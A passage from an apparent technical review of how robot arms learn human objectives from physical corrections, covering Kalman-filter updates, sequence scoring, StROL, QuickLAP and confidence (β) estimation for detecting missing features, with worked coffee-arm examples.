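Suppose that p and n are both 1 for each of the coffee arm's two weights. The value of h is 1 for height but only 0.1 for the laptop, because the planned path passes far enough from the laptop that the laptop weight hardly affects it. After the same push as before, the height weight rises from 0.2 to 0.35 and its variance halves. The laptop weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, and its variance only from 1 to 0.99. The accident does little harm, and the robot is still unsure about the laptop.

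However, this protection depends on h, not on what the person meant. If h were 1 for the laptop too, its weight would fall to 0.45 and its variance would halve, even though the person had not meant to correct anything about the laptop. The filter treats accidental changes as noise that averages out over many corrections, but a consistent sideways pull would not average out.

The formula for the new variance doesn't contain the correction, so the robot can work out how much a correction would reduce its uncertainty before the person gives it. Losey and O'Malley used this to choose informative situations. In their simulations, a robot equally unsure about the laptop and the table chose to start between them. When it was less sure about the table, it started closer to the table. Once the person had stopped giving corrections, the robot could also plan cautiously by preparing for the worst of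 the weightings one standard deviation from its estimate. A robot unsure about the table went around it.

The same property means that a correction that contradicts everything the robot has learned reduces the variance just as much as one that confirms it, so the robot can become confident in weights that explain the person's behaviour badly.

Losey and O'Malley compared the filter with coactive learning in 48 simulated environments. Their simulated person moved only the waypoint with the largest error, which violates the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster than coactive learning. Choosing the environments helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight. They did not test the method with real people.

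### Corrections that make sense only together

All of these rules interpret each correction separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this leads to the wrong conclusion. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so their first push sends one arm the right way but stretches or squeezes the bag. They then push the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push concludes that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

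Li and colleagues instead scored the whole sequence. Each push deforms the path that the previous push produced, which gives a series of paths ξ₁ to ξ_K. In cost form, the score of K pushes under the weights θ is

E(θ) = Σ δ^(K−k) C(ξ_k; θ) + γ Σ ‖u_k‖².

The first sum adds up the costs of the paths, and a δ below 1 gives later paths more influence. The sum includes intermediate paths because a person who cares about the groceries will not crush them on the way to a good final path. The second sum is the person's effort, weighted by γ.

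The probability of the sequence then depends on how close the person came to the best they could have done:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(E*(θ) − E(θ)),

where E*(θ) is the lowest score that any K pushes could have achieved under θ. If the person did not care about the bag's shape, the effort they spent restoring it would be wasted, and they could have achieved a much lower score. This makes the pushes improbable under any weighting that ignores the shape.

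Finding E* is slow because the program has to choose both when and how to push. Li and colleagues computed it before the task by sampling push times at random and optimising the pushes for each sample. They stored one value for each candidate objective, so during the task the robot only had to score the pushes it received.

Nine people corrected the two arms in five episodes each, and the robot had to identify their assigned objective from three candidates. It was right 82.22% of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes and 31.11% of the time when it treated them as independent, about the same as guessing. A third method, which had to wait until the corrections were over and compared only the final path with the original, was right 53.33% of the time.

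The advantage of using the whole sequence depends on the task. In a browser-based navigation study with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but using only the final path was much less accurate when there were two. One arm carrying one cup is closer to the one-robot case, although a person may still have to lower the cup and then straighten it. The method also needs a short list of candidate objectives, whereas the earlier rules can move to any weighting.

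### Learning rules trained on imperfect people

Engineers can also accept that people will push badly and design the update rule around their likely errors. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, began by asking when an update brings the weights closer to the person's true weights θ*. Let e = θ* − θ be the current error and s the change that the rule makes to the weights. The error shrinks if

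‖s‖² < 2 e · s.

The step has to point roughly towards the true weights and must not overshoot them by too much.

In the coffee arm example, a push can meet this condition at first and then violate it. Suppose the person's true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The arm starts at (0.2, 0.5), so the error is (0.3, 0), and the old rule takes the step (0.3, −0.1). The left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.18, so the update helps. If the same push continues for another time step, the error before the second update is (0, 0.1). The left side is still 0.10 but the right side is −0.02, so the second update moves the weights further from the truth.

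Mehta and colleagues kept the old rule but added a correction term to each step, using a neural network trained before the robot interacted with people. To generate training data, they repeatedly sampled a set of true weights from a prior, computed the ideal push for teaching them, and added random error to that push. They trained the network so that as many of these flawed pushes as possible satisfied the inequality. They also limited the correction term to the size of the original update.

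The network tends to map ambiguous pushes to objectives that the designer considered likely. If people usually want a robot arm either to avoid a laptop or to ignore it, a range of similar pushes will teach the arm to avoid the laptop, and pushes in the opposite direction will teach the arm to ignore it.

In simulated corrections of a robot arm, StROL produced lower regret than one-at-a-time learning and the plain update, even when the simulated people were noisier than those in training. When the prior was wrong, it did no better than either. Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with one-at-a-time learning, regret was lower, and they found StROL more intuitive. Some gave up after a few corrections with one-at-a-time learning. The prior covered two of the three tasks, and the significance tests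 pooled all three, so they don't establish how well StROL handled the task outside the prior.

The designer also has to decide how strongly the network may steer the robot. Mehta and colleagues warn that without a limit, the network could stop people from teaching any objective the designer had not expected. The robot might then settle on a more common preference even if a person who wants something unusual pushes it clearly and repeatedly.

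### Adding a spoken sentence

A person who pushes the cup down can also say "keep it lower". *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines pushes with such sentences. It sends each sentence to a large language model, along with the feature changes the push caused, the current weights and a description of the scene. For each feature, the language model returns whether the sentence concerns it, how far its weight should move, and a level of confidence in that number.

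The answer about relevance sets a variance v, which is large for features the sentence concerns and close to zero for the rest. The confidence sets another variance, σ², which is small when the sentence is precise. If μ is the suggested change in the weight, the update for each feature is, in cost form,

θ' = θ − [vσ² / (v + σ²)] ΔΦ + [v / (v + σ²)] μ.

The suggested change dominates when the sentence is precise, and the push dominates when the sentence is vague. Neither has much effect if the feature is irrelevant.

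Suppose the language model suggests raising the coffee arm's height weight by 0.4 and leaving the laptop weight unchanged, with v = 1 for height and v = 0.01 for the laptop. If the sentence is precise (σ² = 0.25), the push adds 0.06 to the height weight and the sentence adds 0.32, raising it from 0.2 to 0.58. If the sentence is vague (σ² = 9), the push adds 0.27 and the sentence adds 0.04, raising it from 0.2 to 0.51. The laptop weight changes by no more than about 0.001 in either case.

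Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the system in a simulated task where an arm had to carry an object around an obstacle. Avoiding the obstacle also took the arm away from its goal, so pushes alone were ambiguous. They measured the mean squared difference between the learned and true weights after normalising both:

| Information used in the update | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Push only | 0.1018 |
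| Push, limited to the features the sentence concerned | 0.1000 |
| Push and sentence | 0.0444 |
| Sentence only | 0.0427 |

Knowing which features the person meant barely helped here. Most of the improvement came from the language model's estimate of how far each weight should move. The result for the sentence alone calls for caution, because the language model was still given the features that the push had changed, and performance dropped when the researchers withheld them.

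Relevance mattered more in a driving simulator. On a two-lane road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.594 from steering corrections alone, 0.303 when the system limited them to the relevant features, and 0.076 with the full method. On a four-lane road with more obstacles, the sentence alone did about as well as the full method (errors of 0.202 and 0.206).

That changed when fifteen people without expertise corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their own words. The full method had a lower error than either steering alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015). Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature, and the system then relied more on the steering. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The participants preferred the full method and found it more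 understandable than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

In a smaller pilot, 12 expert users corrected a real arm with a hand controller while speaking, and language again reduced the error. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each sentence took about three to six seconds. This is long for a 15-second movement like the one in the 2017 study, but Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to cut the delay to less than one second. Their system can only adjust weights on features that the designer supplied, though later researchers used language to add new features.

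### What the timing of a correction reveals

So far, the robot has learned only from pushes, but a person also decides when to push. If people pushed whenever the robot was about to make a mistake and at no other time, the robot could treat the absence of a push as approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how closely people follow this pattern.

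Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the matching hole. For half the participants, the arm's own plan would have succeeded in 75% of attempts, and for the other half in 25%. The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's movement revealed where it was going. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed programme.

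Wang and colleagues found that people withheld more of the necessary corrections from the incompetent arm (p < 0.0001) and gave more unnecessary ones to the competent arm (p = 0.0171). They had expected people to trust the competent arm too much and miss some of its errors, and to interrupt the incompetent one unnecessarily. People also tolerated less deviation from the competent arm before stepping in, unless its movements hid its goal.

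This is a problem for a robot with a badly designed objective, because the people supervising it may correct too few of its mistakes. If the robot treats the absence of a correction as approval, it will conclude that some of those mistakes are acceptable. The incompetent arm in this study never improved however often people corrected it, so the effect might be weaker with a robot that visibly improves.

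The study did support the common assumption that people who put more physical effort into a correction also make it more precise, which fits the penalty on effort in the models of pushing. For the incompetent arm, the link between effort and precision was weaker when its movements made its goal obvious than when it took the shortest path.

Wang and Fitzgerald used the timing of corrections as training data. They turned each of their 876 corrections, from the same kind of placement task, into pairs of better and worse behaviour. They then trained a value function (a cost with the sign reversed) to score the better behaviour in each pair higher.

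They built the pairs in four ways. After an intervention, the corrected path should be better than the rest of the path the robot had planned. They compared the two paths as a whole and, separately, at 30 matching points. Before an intervention, they assumed either that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, or that it improved up to some point and then got worse. In both cases, they paired each moment with the next.

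They then used the learned values for two predictions. One was where the person wanted the object to go, which they scored by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution over places is from one centred on the right place. The other was how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. Lower numbers are better for both, and these come from the runs in which they selected their models:

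| How the pairs were built | Error in the inferred goal (divergence) | Error in the forecast (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| Corrected path against planned path, point by point | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Steadily worse before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Better, then worse before the intervention | 0.239 | 1.109 |

The corrected path is most informative about what the person wants, and the time before the intervention is most informative about when they will step in. Combining the best version of each worked well for both predictions, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the values leading up to an intervention, the combined model's forecasts got worse, so it had learned something about how behaviour deteriorates, not just how bad it was on average.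 They did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it is unclear whether using timing would reduce how many corrections people have to make.

Timing is probably most useful early in a correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that timing improved early predictions of the person's goal, but added little once the robot knew where the gripper had released the object.

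Wang and Fitzgerald used neural networks as the value functions for the results in the table, and also tested a weighted sum of the same features. With the same corrections and point-by-point pairs, the error in the inferred goal rose from 0.073 with the neural networks to 1.574 with the weighted sum, which could not represent the pattern in the data nearly as well.

### A push that concerns none of the features

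None of these methods adds the feature that the coffee arm lacks, distance from the person's body. Suppose a push away from the person's chest changes height by −0.05 and nearness to the laptop by +0.2. With α = 1, one-at-a-time learning cuts the laptop weight from 0.5 to 0.3. The older rule would make the same cut and also raise the height weight slightly. Restricting the update to one feature doesn't help, because the person didn't mean to change either one.

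The other methods can't reliably detect the mistake either. A Kalman filter's uncertainty about the laptop weight would shrink after each such push. Scoring the whole sequence would still compare only the listed objectives, and StROL would pull the weights towards the ones its designer expected. With QuickLAP, the person could say "keep it away from me", and the language model might correctly label the sentence as relevant to none of the features. The weights would then hardly change, and the arm would keep carrying the coffee past the person's chest.

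## Measuring whether any candidate objective explains a correction (2018 to 2020)

Updating the weights by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal when a correction fits none of them, as with the push that moves the coffee away from the person's chest. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot detect this by estimating β, the parameter of the noisily rational model, from the person's behaviour instead of using a fixed value. They took a low estimate as a sign that the robot's model left something out.

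### Predicting where a person will walk

The idea came from work on drones. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) wanted a small quadcopter to cross a room without coming close to a person walking there. The quadcopter predicts the person's path with the noisily rational model, assuming that the person is heading for a known goal and that the cost of a step is its length plus the distance left to the goal afterward.

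Suppose the person is 5 metres from the goal and takes a 1-metre step. A step straight towards the goal has a cost of 5, and a step to the side has a cost of about 6.1. The model makes the straight step about 60,000 times as probable as the sideways one when β = 10, but only about 6% more probable when β = 0.05.

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient and read a low value as a sign that the person is acting erratically. Fisac and colleagues called it model confidence and read it as a measure of how well the model fits. For example, someone who steps sideways to avoid a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, and the step appears random only because the quadcopter's model omits the spill. The quadcopter can't identify the spill from the step, but it can detect that its predictions have become poor.

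It does this by keeping a belief over about ten values of β, which it updates by Bayes' rule each time the person moves. Between updates it flattens the belief slightly, so older observations count for less and confidence can recover once the person has passed the spill. When low values of β become more probable, the predicted positions spread out, and the quadcopter leaves the person more room because the planner rejects any point where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1%. If the person might be heading for one of several goals, the quadcopter keeps a joint belief over the goals and β.

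To test this, the researchers recorded 16 people each walking three routes, then replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared estimating β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. All three versions did about equally well when the person walked straight to a known goal. When the person walked around a spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, the version that estimated β kept further from the person than the other two and finished its flight sooner. When the person headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but estimating β saved several seconds. Both fixed values are extreme, so the comparison doesn't show how much estimating β improves on a sensible value between them.

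Researchers still predict pedestrians' movements this way. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) keep the joint belief over β and the goal. They run the predictions on a graphics processor 125 times a second while a robot moves among several people.

### Estimating β together with the weights

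*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to revising the robot's own objective instead of predicting people. A quadcopter with low confidence in its predictions gives people more room, whereas an arm with low confidence in its interpretation of a correction should change its weights less. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues generalized the method and extended it to demonstrations, in which the person guides the arm through the whole movement.

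In the general form, the robot keeps a belief over pairs, each made up of a weighting θ and a value of β. When the person chooses a trajectory ξ, the robot updates every pair:

P(θ, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × P(θ, β),

where

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(ξ)) / ∫ exp(−β θ · Φ(ξ̄)) dξ̄.

The pairs with β = 0 give every option the same probability, so they act as a benchmark for the rest. In the earlier example, two weightings gave a push probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. If the pairs with β = 0 give that push a probability of 0.01, they fit it better than either weighting does. They fit equally well whatever their weights are, so they leave the robot's belief about the weights unchanged.

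This comparison depends on restricting θ to vectors of length one. Otherwise, θ = (0, 10) with β = 0.3 would predict the same choices as θ = (0, 1) with β = 3. Either β could then describe the same well-explained correction, so the robot could learn nothing from a low value. With the length fixed, the direction of θ represents how the features trade off against each other, and β alone represents how closely the person follows that trade-off.

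### Four routes and two hypotheses

A small invented example shows what the joint belief adds. The robot knows four routes, each with a cost of 0 or 1 for height and 0 or 1 for nearness to the laptop. It has two hypotheses about the person's objective, that only height matters or that only nearness to the laptop matters. β is either 0 or 3, and each of the four combinations of hypothesis and β starts with a probability of 25%.

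Suppose that only height counts and β is 3. A route with a height cost of 0 gets a score of e⁰ = 1, and a route with a height cost of 1 gets e⁻³, or about 0.05. There are two routes of each kind, so the scores add up to 2.1, and dividing by this total gives probabilities of about 0.476 and 0.024. If β is 0, every route has a probability of 0.25. The robot's belief after it sees the person choose one route is then as follows:

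| Route chosen (height cost, laptop cost) | Only height counts, β = 3 | Only the laptop counts, β = 3 | β = 0, under either hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 47.6% | 2.4% | 50.0% |
| (1, 0) | 2.4% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| (1, 1) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 91.3% |
| (0, 0) | 32.8% | 32.8% | 34.4% |

A person who takes the route (0, 1) accepts being near the laptop to keep the cup low, and the first hypothesis explains this choice well. At β = 3, the hypothesis's probability rises from 25% to about 48%, then to 64% and 78% if the person makes the same choice twice more.

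The route (1, 1) is bad on both counts. Someone might still choose it to keep the coffee away from their chest, but neither hypothesis can represent that reason. After one such choice, β = 0 has about 91% of the probability, and after a second it has 99%.

A robot with β fixed at 3 would miss this. After the route (1, 1), it would still give each hypothesis 50%, the same as after (0, 0), which is good in both respects. It would also update more strongly after a single choice. The route (0, 1) would raise its belief that only height matters to 95%, whereas the joint belief gives that hypothesis 73% in total because half of the probability remains on β = 0.

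The problem is more serious when all the hypotheses fit badly but one fits slightly better than the rest. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) tested this with a simulated arm that a person can steer from a keyboard while the robot guesses the goal and helps. They had the arm follow the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The robot compared the known goals only with each other, and its belief in one of them quickly rose to nearly 100%. But the estimated β stayed low for every goal on the list.

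### Demonstrations from 12 people

For a seven-joint arm, the probability of a movement depends on an integral over every movement the person could have made. Bobu and colleagues approximated this integral with 1,500 sample trajectories, drawing random weightings and finding the best path for each. They also limited the weightings to 19 unit vectors and β to nine values between 0.01 and 100, which leaves 171 pairs to update.

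They first illustrated the method with simulated demonstrations. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table put most of the probability on the right weighting, at the highest value of β. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body, so a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the body spread the probability over all the weightings, at the lowest values of β. Both demonstrations were optimal for their own objectives, so the low β came from the missing feature rather than from any lack of skill in the demonstrator.

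Twelve people then guided a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, past a laptop, to just above a table. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weighting with high confidence. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, no weighting stood out and the probability was concentrated at the lowest values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations concentrated it there even more.

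In the laptop task, combining the demonstrations made the robot more certain about the weights but less confident that they explained the demonstrations well. The most probable β was about 100 after one especially good demonstration but about 1 after all 12, because two people had let the cup come too close to the laptop. A method that infers only the weights would show the increased certainty but not the drop in β.

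In both tasks, the feature people cared about was clearly either on the robot's list or missing from it. The results were less clear-cut when avoiding the body also meant avoiding the laptop.

### Estimating β from a push

The robot can process a demonstration after it ends, but it has to respond to a push while the arm is moving. The weights θ can take any value, and updating a belief over many combinations of θ and β would be too slow. In their 2018 paper, Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot first estimate β without knowing θ, then use that estimate to update θ.

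The first step rests on an assumption about how people push. The person decides what feature totals the new path should have, and then tries to produce them with as little force as possible. All pushes that lead to the same totals Φ_D have the same task cost, whatever the weights are, so the term θ · Φ cancels and only the person's effort is left:

P(u | Φ_D, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū.

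Here u is the actual push, λ is the price of effort, and the integral covers every push ū that would have produced Φ_D. To evaluate it, the researchers again used Laplace's method, this time centred on u*, the smallest of those pushes. The result is

P(u | Φ_D, β) ≈ c β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and c does not depend on β. A high β amounts to a prediction that the person will waste little effort. The factor β^(k/2) favours high values, because a narrow prediction gives more probability to the pushes it covers, while the exponential penalises them for any effort the person did waste. The best β balances the two. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

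k / 2β − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = 0,

and therefore

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The estimate is high when the person's push was close to the smallest one that would have produced the same feature change, and low when it was much larger. The extra force probably served a purpose that the robot's features don't measure.

Suppose a person can push only down or sideways, so k = 2, and that λ = 1. Downward force changes height, a feature the robot knows, but sideways force changes no feature it knows. The person pushes with 3 units of force down and 0.5 sideways. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 units straight down, so the difference in squared force is 9.25 − 9 = 0.25 and β̂ is 4. Another person pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, because they mainly want the cup away from their chest. The difference is then 25 − 9 = 16, and β̂ is 1/16. Both pushes lower the cup by the same amount,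 so the 2017 rule would have changed the height weight equally after each.

People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues calculated β̂ separately for each one. Suppose the sideways force of 0.5 in the first push moves the cup towards the laptop. The smallest push that changes the laptop feature by the same amount is 0.5 sideways, so the wasted effort for that feature is 9.25 − 0.25 = 9, and β̂ is 1/9. The push therefore looks accidental for the laptop feature, although it looks deliberate for height, where β̂ is 4. Calculating β̂ separately gives the robot some protection against clumsy pushes as well as against missing features.

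More recent work gives each feature its own β within the model of the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses these values to find features that a person's demonstrations covered poorly, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the diagnosis to choose what the robot should ask next. In both, a low β indicates a feature that the robot already has but the person's teaching neglected.

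### Deciding whether the features explain a push

The formula for β̂ has no built-in cut-off between high and low values. Bobu and colleagues handle this with a hidden variable E, which is 1 if some weighting of the robot's features explains the push well and 0 if none does. To relate E to β̂, they needed pushes for which they already knew the value of E.

The researchers asked 12 more people to correct one aspect of the arm's movement: the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The arm followed a fixed path without learning, and people pushed it only once during each run. Afterwards, the researchers analysed the recordings with different lists of features. A push to straighten the cup counted as well explained when the robot's list included the cup's angle and poorly explained when it did not.

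β̂ was significantly higher for well-explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For poorly explained pushes it was close to zero, and for well-explained ones it varied widely, since some people pushed more efficiently than others. The poorly explained pushes still changed the robot's known features by a considerable amount, so a rule that learned from every push would have changed the weights for no good reason.

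The difference is real but small for any single push. An F value of 9.91 with 521 residual degrees of freedom means that the kind of push accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. The 521 degrees of freedom also suggest that this analysis, like the 2017 study's, treated many measurements from the same people as independent.

For each feature, the researchers fitted one curve to the β̂ values of the well-explained pushes and another to those of the poorly explained ones. They used chi-squared distributions, a family of lopsided curves over positive numbers. If both kinds of push are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

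P(E = 1 | β̂) = P(β̂ | E = 1) / [P(β̂ | E = 1) + P(β̂ | E = 0)].

For example, if a β̂ of 1/16 is nine times as common among poorly explained pushes as among well-explained ones, the probability that the robot's features explain the push is 0.1.

The second step is to update the weights. If E = 1, the robot interprets the feature change as the 2017 method did. If E = 0, it treats the change as random noise around the planned path, which carries no information about θ. Combining the two cases with a bell-curve prior around the current weights gives the softened update

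θ' = θ − αw(Φ_D − Φ_R),

where w is the probability that the features explain the push, given both β̂ and the size of the feature change. At w = 1 this is the 2017 rule, and at w = 0 the weights don't change. In the earlier coffee arm example, the 2017 rule raised the height weight from 0.2 to 0.5. If w is 0.1, the weight rises only to 0.23.

During a task, the robot has to search for u* and calculate β̂ before each update. The researchers wanted to repeat the whole cycle, including planning, 60 times a second, but planning takes too long for that, so the robot ignores further pushes until it has finished. People usually feel the arm change course while they are still pushing, and then let go.

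### What the designer has to calibrate

The softened update needs more preparation than the 2017 rule. The simplest setting is λ. Doubling it halves every β̂, for the labelled pushes and the new ones alike, so its value doesn't matter as long as the designer keeps it constant.

The harder choice is ν, which sets how narrowly the noise model for poorly explained pushes concentrates around the planned path. For a single feature with change ΔΦ, the multiplier is

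w = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀),

with

p₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) exp(−θ'ΔΦ) and p₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) √(ν/π) exp(−νΔΦ²).

The new weight θ' appears on both sides of the update, so the robot has to solve for it numerically. Suppose that β̂ alone gives a probability of 0.1 that the features explain the push, and that the other numbers are those of the coffee arm (a height weight of 0.2, a change of −0.3 and α = 1). The effect of ν is then large:

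| ν | Multiplier w | New height weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A very small ν makes the noise model spread probability so thinly that any particular change gets almost none, while a very large ν concentrates probability near zero change, making a change of 0.3 nearly impossible. In both cases the robot infers that its features explain the push and takes almost the full step, despite the low β̂. Bobu and colleagues warn against both extremes.

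A suitable ν also depends on how far people move the arm. With ν = 3, a push that changed height by −1.5 would get more than 99% of the usual step, even if β̂ again gave a probability of only 0.1. If the designer calibrates the arm with gentle pushes, the arm could learn too much from a forceful push that its features don't explain.

The designer also needs labelled pushes to fit the curves for β̂ and to check that ν works. Each feature has its own pair of curves, so adding a feature means collecting more data, and Bobu and colleagues had no way to automate the process. They produced their examples of poorly explained pushes by hiding features they had already thought of. It is harder to test whether β̂ behaves the same way when a person corrects something no designer anticipated.

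Collecting data with a known objective has worked well in a related setting. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people objectives that the robot already knew, recorded their demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop the robot, and fitted β to these responses. They used four objectives and five responses for each. In simulated grid worlds, the fitted β led to much better learning than a default of 1 when the simulated person made many mistakes, and worked about as well as the true value. They fitted one β for each type of feedback, whereas the arm estimates a new one for each push.

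They also found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. If a person chooses an option with a cost 2 units higher than the best one, the probability of that choice under the person's true objective is at most e⁻² (about 14%) when β = 1, and at most e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.005%) when β = 5. A robot that assumes too high a β can therefore rule out the true objective because of one mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, the true objective remains among the best explanations at any β. For the coffee arm, this suggests that the designer should prefer settings that make the robot doubt too many pushes rather than trust too many, although people may then have to repeat some good corrections.

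### Testing the softened update on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues then compared the softened update with the 2017 rule in a study with 12 participants, none of whom had used the arm before. The arm carried a cup from the participant to a table. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants tried both update rules on all four tasks without knowing how either worked. As in the 2017 study, the researchers chose the correct objective and showed participants the movement they should teach.

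The study measured regret as the difference in feature totals between the actual movement and the ideal one. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower with the softened update (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two rules did equally well (p = 0.9991), so there was no sign that giving some pushes less weight made the robot worse at learning from good ones.

The researchers also added up the distance that the weights travelled during each task, which is long when the robot keeps changing its estimate and then changing it back. The softened update shortened this distance when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025) and made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.1584). In one example, a person repeatedly pushed an arm to keep a cup upright, but the arm's objective included only distance from the table. The 2017 rule changed the table weight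 in response to these pushes, and the arm's path became wavy as the weight went up and down. With the softened update, β̂ was low and the path stayed smooth.

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the softened update, including less need to undo their own corrections (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, since an F value of 9.15 with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the result would be significant either way.

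The study did not include one-at-a-time learning, which also aims to reduce unintended changes. The comparison would have been possible, because the researchers' published code, *beta adaptive pHRI*, includes the 2017 rule, one-at-a-time learning and the softened update as three settings of the same system. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from estimating confidence and how much from simply learning less from side effects.

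Participants did not think the softened update made the arm better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). In half of the tasks, the arm had no feature for what they were trying to teach, and smaller update steps could not add one. A person who wants the coffee kept away from their chest would still have to hold the arm away throughout the movement, although their pushes would be less likely to send the cup over the laptop.

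## What low confidence shows and how the robot should respond

Bobu and colleagues take a low β as a sign that the robot lacks a feature, but this inference can fail. The robot may stay confident despite lacking a feature, because one of its other features happens to fit what the person did. It may also lose confidence when it has every feature it needs, because the person is clumsy or its model of how people behave is wrong.

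### A known feature can stand in for a missing one

When 12 people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, the robot's confidence fell, as it should have. Bobu and colleagues then had them repeat the task from a different position. Some people took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, the robot spread its belief over all the weightings at the lowest values of β. Others also kept the cup well clear of the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, the robot was highly confident that the person cared only about the laptop.

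The same error can occur in the four-route example. A person who takes the route (1, 0) carries the cup high and far from the laptop. They may have chosen it only to keep the coffee away from their chest, but the robot still assigns 48% probability to the hypothesis that only the laptop matters, with β = 3, and 78% after three such choices. A person who cared about the laptop would have made the same choices.

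The mistake does little harm while the laptop stays where it is, because a path that avoids the laptop also avoids the person. Suppose someone moves the laptop, and the path that protects the person's chest now runs past it. The person takes that path anyway, and the robot sees the route (1, 1). This choice cuts the probability of the laptop hypothesis from 78% to 25% and raises the probability of β = 0 from 22% to 75%. If the laptop had stayed put and the person had chosen (1, 0) a fourth time, the laptop hypothesis would have risen to 87%, so more demonstrations in the old layout would not have exposed the robot's error.

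Variation between people also helps lower the robot's confidence in a wrong objective. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations from the new position, the robot still inferred that people were avoiding the laptop, but with less confidence than when they really had been.

Ngui and colleagues deliberately varied the scene. In one of their simulated tasks, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from one object also moved it away from the other, so none of the models they tested could identify which object mattered. They then replayed the same robot movement, this time moving the laptop out of the arm's way. A model given each object's position relative to the robot's hand now learned to avoid the laptop. Models that had to infer these relative positions penalized too wide an area. The researchers produced the examples themselves,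 so it isn't clear whether ordinary users would choose such informative changes.

### Why a richer hypothesis space makes each correction less telling

The more features a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them can stand in for the missing one. A weighting counts a correction as an improvement if the correction lowers the total cost, that is, if θ · (Φ_D − Φ_R) is negative. With three features, any three corrections that change the features in independent directions satisfy this condition for some weighting, whatever the person had in mind. With 30 features, the same is true of any 30 such corrections. Even if the feature changes were completely random, there would still be a 50% chance that one weighting fits them all after twice as many corrections as there are features. (This assumes that weights can be negative. Contradictions appear sooner if they can't.)

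The robot needs corrections that pull the known features in different directions, so that a wrong weighting that fits one correction fails on another. Repeating the same correction doesn't help, because a weighting that explains the first push also explains its copies. Bobu and colleagues likewise call for greater variety as well as more input.

### Low confidence without a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues also found the opposite error. They asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this, which summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole path. The best path by this measure lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looks more natural but scores much worse. If the cup starts 45 centimetres up and the path has ten points, lowering it immediately gives a total of 45, while lowering it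 by 5 centimetres at each step gives 225.

After one demonstration of this kind, the robot favoured several weightings that involved the table, but none clearly over the others. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, it identified the right weighting with reasonably high β. In the original body-avoidance task, however, pooling 12 demonstrations left the robot even less confident than one did. More data can therefore distinguish a feature that is hard to demonstrate from one that is missing, at least when the demonstrations, despite people's errors, share a pattern that the known feature explains. But a household robot usually has one person to learn from, and that person may not want to give 12 demonstrations.

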